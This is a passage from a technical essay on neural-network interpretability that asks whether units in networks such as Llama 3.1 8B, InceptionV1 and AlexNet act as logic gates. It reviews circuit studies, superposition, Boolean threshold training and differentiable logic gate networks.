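If positive outputs count as true, this unit computes XNOR. A gated unit read as a logic gate therefore does not necessarily compute a k-of-n rule, or any other threshold function, even when its inputs are two-valued. In Llama, the inputs generally are not two-valued, because the units receive a normalized list of decimal numbers.

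### How many inputs matter

An ordinary unit usually has a few strong inputs and many weak ones. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1's curve detectors get most of their input from earlier curve and line detectors. The curve detectors also have a long tail of smaller connections, many of which the researchers do not understand. Weak connections can matter in combination, as they did in the rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted from image classifiers.

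Arora and colleagues measured how many units and connections Llama 3.1 8B needs for a simple skill. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They selected a circuit of the units that contributed most to the choice and fixed all the others at their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains. It is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 if it does no better than when every unit is fixed.

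About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 units were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, even though the method counts a unit separately for each token. Fixing those 200 units at their averages instead removed almost all of the preference, so the circuit was also necessary.

Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important units and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, an average of about 100 per unit. Nothing suggests that the connections' weights are similar enough for a short k-of-n rule to describe a unit. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many units for a person to interpret easily.

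Their connection strengths also contain less information than a gate would. The method estimates how much one unit contributed to another on a given prompt by treating each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication for that prompt. Two inputs with large contributions could belong to an AND, which needs both, or to an OR, which needs only one.

Training can reduce the number of connections a model uses for a task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. At the same level of task performance, these circuits had about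 one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. (A node can be a unit or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes a value.) It works in two steps:

1. Two units in the first layer examine each token. One is positive for an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
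2. A later attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

The first unit is a good candidate for an OR gate, "single mark or double mark". However, one token cannot be both, so the case where both inputs are true, which distinguishes OR from XOR, never occurs. The second unit has three relevant levels, positive, negative and near zero, so a single threshold between true and false would lose information. The attention head mainly fetches a value from another position in the text, which is awkward to describe as a gate over a fixed list of inputs.

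A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether a list of lists needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding tokens and stores the result as a graded measure of nesting depth. Another attention head then acts as a threshold and responds only when the depth is high enough. This last step resembles a gate, except that its input is graded rather than binary.

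Because the graded input is an average over tokens, the same number of brackets gives a smaller value in a longer list. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list with one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would mislead the model, and such lists did mislead it. The same kind of list also misled ordinary models of similar ability. Reading the circuit as a gate that is "true if the list is nested" would have given no reason to expect this failure.

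Gao and colleagues tested the circuits much as Arora and colleagues did. The models could still do the tasks when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average, and they did much worse when the circuit itself was fixed. But Gao and colleagues explained circuits in detail for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

These models satisfy the third condition only because training forced most of their weights to zero. Gao and colleagues say such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The difference from ordinary models seems to extend to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be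 explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

### One meaning per unit

Some units respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that is active for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Calling it an OR of these three features might be accurate but would not explain much, because a later unit that detects cars needs input from other units to distinguish them from cats. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

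Such units may result from superposition, in which a network stores or computes more features than it has units, so each unit serves several. The car detector described above seems to be an example, because the next layer spreads its signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, and that it works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

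Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units have any special meaning. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolution layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's accuracy need not change. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same research, reports that after the upper layers were retrained, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Single units therefore tend to have clearer meanings than arbitrary combinations, although the network can be about as accurate without this property.

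Batch normalization appears to weaken this tendency. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognize scenes, with and without batch normalization in its convolution layers. Accuracy was 50.5% with normalization and 50.0% without it. They measured interpretability by counting the units that match a concept, and report that batch normalization "seems to decrease interpretability significantly". They suspect that by evening out the scale of activations, normalization makes it easier for training to rotate features away from individual units.

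The formula for batch normalization supports part of this explanation. A positive γ preserves the order of a unit's outputs, so adding normalization to a trained unit would not change which positions are in its top 0.5%, or its label. Batch normalization also treats each unit separately, so it cannot mix units by itself. Most of the effect must come from the different weights that the network learns. The evidence is limited, though, because Bau and colleagues compared only one network with batch normalization to several without it, all with the same older design.

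The results from language models are more encouraging. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues traced the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to 257 units. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a chosen number. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's name. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name capitals of other states.

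Rescaling the activation of a single unit from the "say a capital" group had a similar effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, it could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the unit has a consistent role on these questions, but it may have other roles elsewhere, and the researchers selected both the task and the 23 units. Even in the weight-sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept a single meaning across all the training text.

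### Gates spread over groups of units

A network can also divide one gate among several units. In the simplest case, two units compute the same gate and each supplies half of the signal. In the earlier XOR network, the output unit adds A OR B, subtracts A AND B and has a bias of −0.5. We can replace the OR unit with two identical ones, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5. If we then delete one of them, the total for a single true input falls from 0.5 to 0, so the network always returns false. Doubling the remaining unit's outgoing weight repairs the network. Someone who only tested deleting each unit in turn would conclude that both are essential, though the network needs only one.

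Larger networks overlap their gates in more complicated ways. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 two-valued inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output to compute an OR of eight ANDs. Each input belonged to exactly one AND. The network had twice as many hidden units as ANDs, so each AND could have had its own unit.

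Instead, the network used a group of units for each AND. For example, the paired inputs x₃ and x₁₁ both have positive weights into units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each of these units has a negative bias, so it responds clearly only when enough of its positively weighted inputs are true. Adler and colleagues call this soft Boolean logic because each unit approximates an AND with decimal weights and a graded output.

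The groups overlap. Unit 4 belongs to four of them, so it has positive weights on eight inputs. If those weights were equal and we ignored the other inputs, unit 4 would be a gate for "at least 2 of these 8". Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and only 4 of those are ANDs in the formula. For instance, unit 4 responds about as strongly when x₃ and x₄ are true as when x₃ and x₁₁ are true, even though x₃ and x₄ belong to different ANDs.

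The network distinguishes the two cases by combining units. The correct pair, x₃ and x₁₁, activates all six units in its group, while x₃ and x₄ activate only units 0 and 4. Other hidden units have negative weights to the output, so their activation pushes the output away from true. One of these, unit 3, has positive weights on both x₃ and x₄, so it responds strongly to the wrong pair. Its weights on x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs, so it responds much less to the correct pair.

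Adler and colleagues read this structure from the weights without running the network. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the input whose weights were most similar. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, this almost always recovered every pair. The method requires knowing that the formula consists of pairs, but the result shows that a network can have a simple logical description even if none of its units does.

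Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping groups because there are many more ways to arrange them than to give each AND its own unit. They also looked for this kind of coding in larger problems with ANDs of four inputs. Their Red Hat blog post reports that the expected pattern of four positive weights appeared about twice as often as it would by chance in the smallest hidden layers, and almost 1.7 times as often with 128 units. With these ratios, the networks may also be using other methods.

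### When every unit contributes to every gate

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes a network in which the groups overlap completely. It has 1,000 ReLU units and 100 two-valued inputs, exactly three of which are true at a time. A second layer has to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs.

Training gave almost every first-layer weight one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. The positive value appeared on about three quarters of the inputs, in a pattern that looked random. For any pair of inputs, the units therefore fall into four classes, according to the weights they give the two inputs. The table shows each class's output with a bias of 0.05, leaving out the other 98 inputs. The last column adds the outputs of the first and fourth classes, subtracts those of the second and third, and multiplies the result by 4.

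| True inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination is exactly AND, although most of the units in it are not AND gates. The other inputs add noise, which the second layer reduces by averaging over all the units in each class. A different combination of the same outputs gives XOR, so the gate depends as much on how the next layer combines the units' outputs as on the units themselves. Newgas found a similar pattern of readout weights after freezing the first layer at random values.

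The network used this design even when it had enough units to give every AND its own unit. Newgas estimates that spreading each AND over many units causes less error than using a small group, as long as few inputs are true at once. With ten or more true inputs, the network began to switch to cruder solutions, such as adding the AND's two inputs. The task is artificial and the analysis relies on approximations, so it is unclear how common such circuits are in larger networks.

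With the same numbers, the unit also acts as a NOR gate, though this calculation is not in Newgas's paper. If all three true inputs have a weight of 0.1, the unit's output is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35. If even one of them has a weight of −0.25, the total is at most 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0, so the unit is off. With three true inputs, the unit therefore has only two output levels and is a NOR gate over the roughly 25 inputs with negative weights. This would be only approximately true in a real trained network, because the weights vary a little and the total can land right at the cut-off. Even exact descriptions of this kind for all 1,000 units would not include any of the 4,950 ANDs that the network computes.

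## Can a network be trained so that the gate reading is guaranteed?

Training can guarantee the gate reading in two quite different ways, at least for small networks on suitable data. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, keep units that add up weighted inputs but train them under a rule that allows only a few simple gates. This method has so far solved only small problems. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, remove the weights and use training to choose a gate for each unit. Their method works on photographs, but its circuits can contain millions of gates.

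### A margin that limits the number of inputs

Elser and Lal's units take inputs of −1 or 1 and output the sign of their weighted sum. Training imposes two further requirements. The squares of a unit's weights must add up to m, the number of its inputs. The sum must also keep a minimum distance from zero, called the margin, on every training example:

|w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ| ≥ √(m/R)

The user chooses R, the support limit. (Elser and Lal write it as σ, which has nothing to do with the standard deviation in batch normalization.)

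Together these requirements make most inputs irrelevant. An input is relevant if reversing it changes the output for at least one setting of the other inputs. If a unit has n relevant inputs, then n ≤ R. To prove this, suppose first that the irrelevant inputs have zero weight.

1. Take the relevant input with the smallest weight, and let w be that weight's magnitude. For some setting of the other inputs, reversing this one changes the sign of the sum, so the others' total t must be smaller in magnitude than w.
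2. In that setting, the sum is either t + w or t − w. One of these has magnitude w − |t|, so the unit's margin is at most w.
3. The n squared weights add up to m, and each is at least w². Therefore nw² ≤ m, which gives w ≤ √(m/n).
4. The required margin √(m/R) cannot exceed w, so it cannot exceed √(m/n) either. Hence n ≤ R.

If some irrelevant inputs have non-zero weights, we can set those weights to zero and scale up the rest until their squares again add up to m. This never narrows the margin, so the bound still holds.

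For example, a unit with 33 inputs and R = 3 needs a margin of √11, or about 3.32. Three weights of 3.32 just satisfy this, because the sum of three such terms always has magnitude at least 3.32. Five equal weights would each have magnitude 2.57, and the magnitude of their sum can be as low as 2.57, which is below the margin.

### Which gates are left

With R = 3, a unit has either one relevant input or three. It cannot have two, because the input with the larger weight would always determine the sign. A unit with one relevant input copies or negates it. With three, the weights must have equal magnitudes, so the unit is a majority gate, possibly with negated inputs.

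Every unit also receives a constant input of −1, which acts as a bias. If the constant is one of the three relevant inputs, the unit becomes a two-input gate. The table gives the signs of the weights.

| Gate | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on the constant −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | + | + | + |
| OR | + | + | − |
| NOR | − | − | + |
| NAND | − | − | − |

Every unit can therefore compute NOR through the signs of its weights, without batch normalization. A support limit of 5 adds five-input majority gates. A limit of 7 or more also allows weights in the ratio 2:1:1:1, which do not give a k-of-n gate.

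### What the unit must have seen

The proof covers every combination of inputs, but training enforces the margin only on the training examples. The bound therefore requires, as Elser and Lal state, that every pattern of the unit's relevant inputs occur during training. Three relevant inputs have only eight patterns, so a few hundred varied examples will often include them all. The bound is certain to hold for the first layer if the training data contain every possible input string.

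The guarantee can fail in deeper layers, where two units may always have the same output. A unit that uses this output can then split a weight between the two copies. Suppose it has 33 inputs and gives four of them weights a, a, a/2 and a/2, the last two being the copies, and gives the rest zero. The squares of the weights add up to 33, so 2.5a² = 33 and a is about 3.63. The unit has four non-zero weights and still exceeds the required margin on every pattern that occurs. If the copies ever disagreed, their contributions would cancel, and the total would be zero whenever the other two inputs also disagreed.

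Elser and Lal found more varied weights of this kind in the upper layers of their networks, while the first-layer weights were close to the predicted values. They consider the variety harmless because two copies of the same signal always match. We agree when the circuit forces them to match. But if two units match only because the training set is small, the unit that receives their outputs may behave differently on new data. Checking the trained weights with the exact methods for single units would show which gates hold for all inputs.

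### Training without gradients

A sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so Elser and Lal avoid gradient descent and treat training as a search for numbers that meet all the requirements at once. Their program keeps a separate copy of the network's weights, inputs and outputs for each training example, and uses two kinds of correction:

- Correction A changes the numbers at each unit as little as possible so that the unit obeys its threshold rule and margin, regardless of its neighbours.
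- Correction B changes the numbers as little as possible so that the copies agree. Each unit's output must equal the inputs it supplies to later units, and the weights must be the same for all examples.

If z is the list of all these numbers and β is a step size, each iteration replaces z by

z + β(B(2A(z) − z) − A(z))

When the bracket reaches zero, the search has found a network that meets both sets of requirements. Until then, the distance between the two corrected versions, called the gap, can grow as well as shrink. This lets the search leave a dead end, but there is no proof that the search will find a solution whenever one exists.

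As a small test, Elser and Lal trained a three-layer network on the multiplication table for two-bit numbers, which has 16 rows. Of its 12 units, three became copies, eight became AND gates and one became an OR gate. An exhaustive search showed that the smallest circuit of two-input AND and OR gates needs eight gates, not counting negations. The trained network used nine, although nothing in the training rewarded using fewer gates.

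### Rebuilding a circuit from examples

For a harder test, Elser and Lal generated two random circuits, each turning a 32-bit input into a 32-bit output through five layers of gates. Each gate had an even chance of being a copy gate, which passes on a single input. The remaining gates were AND or OR in one circuit and three-input majority in the other, and each connection had an even chance of being negated. The network they trained had five layers of 32 units, with every unit connected to every unit in the previous layer. It had to learn both the wiring and the gates from pairs of input and output strings.

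With 128 examples, the network predicted new output bits with well under 100% accuracy. With 256 or more, accuracy appeared to be approaching 100%, though some runs had not reached it after a million iterations. These results agree with a rough estimate of how many examples are needed. Elser and Lal estimate that specifying such a circuit takes about 1,868 bits, while each example supplies about 10.6 bits for the AND/OR circuit and 14.2 for the majority circuit, which implies about 176 examples for the first and 132 for the second.

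Ordinary gradient training did far worse. On the majority circuit with 256 examples, a ReLU network of the same shape learned all the training strings but predicted only about 74% of new output bits correctly and got fewer than one new string in 400 entirely right. Elser and Lal also tried four networks closer to logic. The table gives their accuracy on new output bits.

| Gradient-trained network | 128 examples | 512 examples |
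|---|---|---|
| Real-valued weights, tanh outputs | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| Real-valued weights, outputs of ±1 | 69.2% | 84.8% |
| Weights of equal magnitude, ReLU outputs | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Weights of equal magnitude, outputs of ±1, batch normalization | 66.3% | 66.4% |

Each figure comes from a single random start, so small differences mean little.

The network in the last row, a binarized network of the usual type, did worst. Its units get their thresholds from batch normalization, and nothing makes these match the values that AND, OR or majority would need. A more basic obstacle is that each unit's 32 weights all have the same magnitude. Every unit that is not constant therefore depends on all 32 inputs, and no threshold can make it ignore 29 of them. The network would have to build a majority of three from combinations of much wider gates. Elser and Lal note that it also fitted its training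 data poorly, and that the experiment does not separate this limitation from difficulty in training.

An obvious remedy is to force a network's weights to be sparse during gradient training. Elser and Lal tested this on Rule 30, which updates a row of two-valued cells. Each cell's new value is x XOR (y OR z), where x, y and z are the old values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. When they kept only the three largest weights of each unit after every training step, the network could not learn even its training examples, getting 61% to 66% of the bits right. A softer penalty on non-zero weights gave perfect accuracy on new rows after training on 160 examples, but it failed on the random circuits. The constraint search therefore succeeded in some cases where comparable restrictions on gradient descent did not.

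However, the method needs data that a network of simple gates can reproduce exactly, and Elser and Lal acknowledge that data "taken from the wild" usually come with no assurance of this. If no exact solution exists, the search returns an approximate one, whose units need not all meet the margin, so the gate reading is no longer guaranteed. Their experiments with handwritten digits are of this kind. One network had to represent 1,024 black-and-white images of the digit 4 by 16 typical ones. The typical images matched 81.0% of the pixels, slightly fewer than the 82.6% for a standard clustering method. The current program also runs on a single processor core, and nobody appears to have tried the method on anything near the size of a modern image classifier.

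### Choosing from sixteen gates

Petersen and colleagues build differentiable logic gate networks, in which every unit is a gate with two inputs. The program picks each unit's inputs at random before training and keeps them fixed. Training decides only which of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs the unit computes. In the 2019 networks with soft negation, training also chose between gates, but only between OR and NOR, and apparently for a whole layer at a time.

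To make gradient descent possible, the values lie anywhere between 0 and 1 during training. Petersen and colleagues interpret each value as the probability that a signal is true, and replace each gate by the probability that its output is true when the inputs are independent. For inputs a and b, four of the 16 formulas are:

- AND: ab
- OR: a + b − ab
- NOR: 1 − a − b + ab
- XOR: a + b − 2ab

Each unit stores 16 learned numbers, which a standard formula converts into probabilities p₁ to p₁₆. Its output during training is the weighted average

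p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b)

where f₁ to f₁₆ are the gate formulas. After training, the unit keeps its likeliest gate and discards the others. To classify an image, the finished network divides its last layer into one group of gates per class and picks the class whose group has the most true outputs. It has no weights or normalization, so each unit's gate is certain by construction.

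Petersen and colleagues counted how often training selected each of the 16 available gates in one of these networks, a CIFAR-10 model with four layers of 12,000 gates.

| Layer | Gates that stood out |
|---|---|
| First | AND, NAND, OR and NOR |
| Second and third | copies and negations of a single input |
| Fourth | XOR and XNOR |

NOR was one of several common choices in the first layer, and the last layer most often used XOR and XNOR, the two functions that an ordinary single unit cannot compute. Petersen and colleagues also tried offering fewer kinds of gate, but the full set of 16 always performed better. The proportions come from one randomly wired network and may not hold elsewhere, but they don't support the idea that training generally favors NOR.

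### From a mixture to a single gate

Keeping only each unit's most likely gate changes the network. Suppose a unit ends training with probabilities of 60% for AND and 40% for OR. With inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.4 during training, but 0 once only AND is kept. Petersen and colleagues found that most units came close to a single gate, and that converting the network this way changed accuracy on MNIST by less than 0.1%.

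Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that training on CIFAR-10, a harder task, can take days to weeks and may leave almost half the network unused. They added random noise to the choice of gates and used one definite gate per unit when computing outputs during training. These changes reduced the accuracy lost in conversion by 98%, eliminated the unused gates and made training 4.5 times faster.

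Near-certainty about each unit's gate does not guarantee a good circuit. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves this with an artificial construction. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 units feed a sum whose ideal value is 10, and each unit is 99% "always false" and 1% "always true". During training, each unit outputs 0.01, so the sum is exactly 10. Keeping only the likeliest gate makes every unit false and the sum drops to 0, even though a circuit with ten true units would give exactly 10. With more units, each one can be even closer to certain and the error stays the same.

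Gerlach also compared ways of making the switch on CIFAR-10. The simplest alternative to converting at the end of training is to fix every gate partway through and keep training whatever can still change. The table compares these two methods for three of the study's convolutional networks.

| Network | Gates fixed at the end | Gates fixed partway |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, small | 64.6% | 66.4% |
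| Compact, medium | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| TreeLogicNet, small | 59.3% | 60.5% |

A more elaborate method, which fixes each gate once this seems likely to reduce the error, gave similar results.

### How accurate and how large

Accuracy increases with the number of gates. On MNIST, Petersen and colleagues reached 97.7% with 48,000 gates and 98.5% with 384,000, about as good as conventional networks. On CIFAR-10, they reached 51.3% with 48,000 gates and only 62.1% with 5.12 million.

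One reason is that the wiring is random and does not reflect which pixels are neighbours. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) describes a version that can detect local patterns in an image. It reached 86.3% accuracy with 61 million gates, below the 93.3% of the residual network that Frankle and colleagues trained on the same images.

Later work has mostly made training easier. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding layers still reduced accuracy in earlier designs, and traces the problem to the way each unit stores its choice of gate. Its new way of storing that choice needs a quarter as many learned numbers and 8.5 times fewer training steps. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) trains the connections along with the gates,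 so a unit is no longer limited to two randomly chosen inputs.

### Is a list of gates an explanation?

Training can guarantee the gate reading for small circuits. Elser and Lal traced one output of their Rule 30 network back through the larger weights and found that it depended on three input cells, through gates that implemented the rule exactly. Another output of the same network computed the same rule with different gates, including two majority gates, so guaranteed gates do not make the explanation unique. A reader can also still reorder the units within a layer or use De Morgan's law to relabel a hidden AND as an OR.

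The strongest claims for readability come from work on tabular data, such as medical records. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (2024) presents networks that learn both their gates and their wiring, and whose decisions follow logical rules. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes the result as "a clear, human-readable logical formula". That description is plausible for the smallest networks. On three classic puzzle-like classification tasks, Petersen and colleagues needed only 72 to 144 gates, which a patient person could work through.

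Reading 61 million gates at one per second without a break would take the same person almost two years, and would not reveal what any group of gates was for. Weight-sparse transformers have a different problem, because a circuit may have only a handful of connections but its units need not be gates.

Each gate in the four-layer CIFAR-10 network has two inputs, so a gate in the last layer depends on at most 2⁴ = 16 input bits, and a computer can list its whole truth table in 65,536 rows. Each input bit records whether one colour value of one pixel exceeds a cut-off. But random wiring may join pixels from opposite corners of the image, so even a gate that computes a short rule may not describe anything a person would recognize. For each of the ten classes, the network counts how many of 1,200 such rules are true. We can say exactly why it chose "ship" for one photograph by listing the rules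 that were true. A general account of what it treats as a ship would have to cover all the combinations of rules that could win the count, and such lists become unmanageably long even for one gate with 100 inputs.

Wormald, Koblah and colleagues (2025), in *eXpLogic*, set out to explain the types of logic and the patterns in trained logic gate networks, which suggests that they did not consider the list of gates sufficient. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with access to the gates can predict or repair a network's mistakes better than people studying an ordinary network of equal accuracy, and this is the test we would most like to see.

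Another option is to train a logic gate network to imitate an ordinary one. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explores this for tabular data and describes logic networks as "easier to trust but harder to improve", because they are difficult to train and soon stop gaining accuracy. Imitation may help with that, but we could read the copy perfectly and still not know which gates, if any, the original contains.
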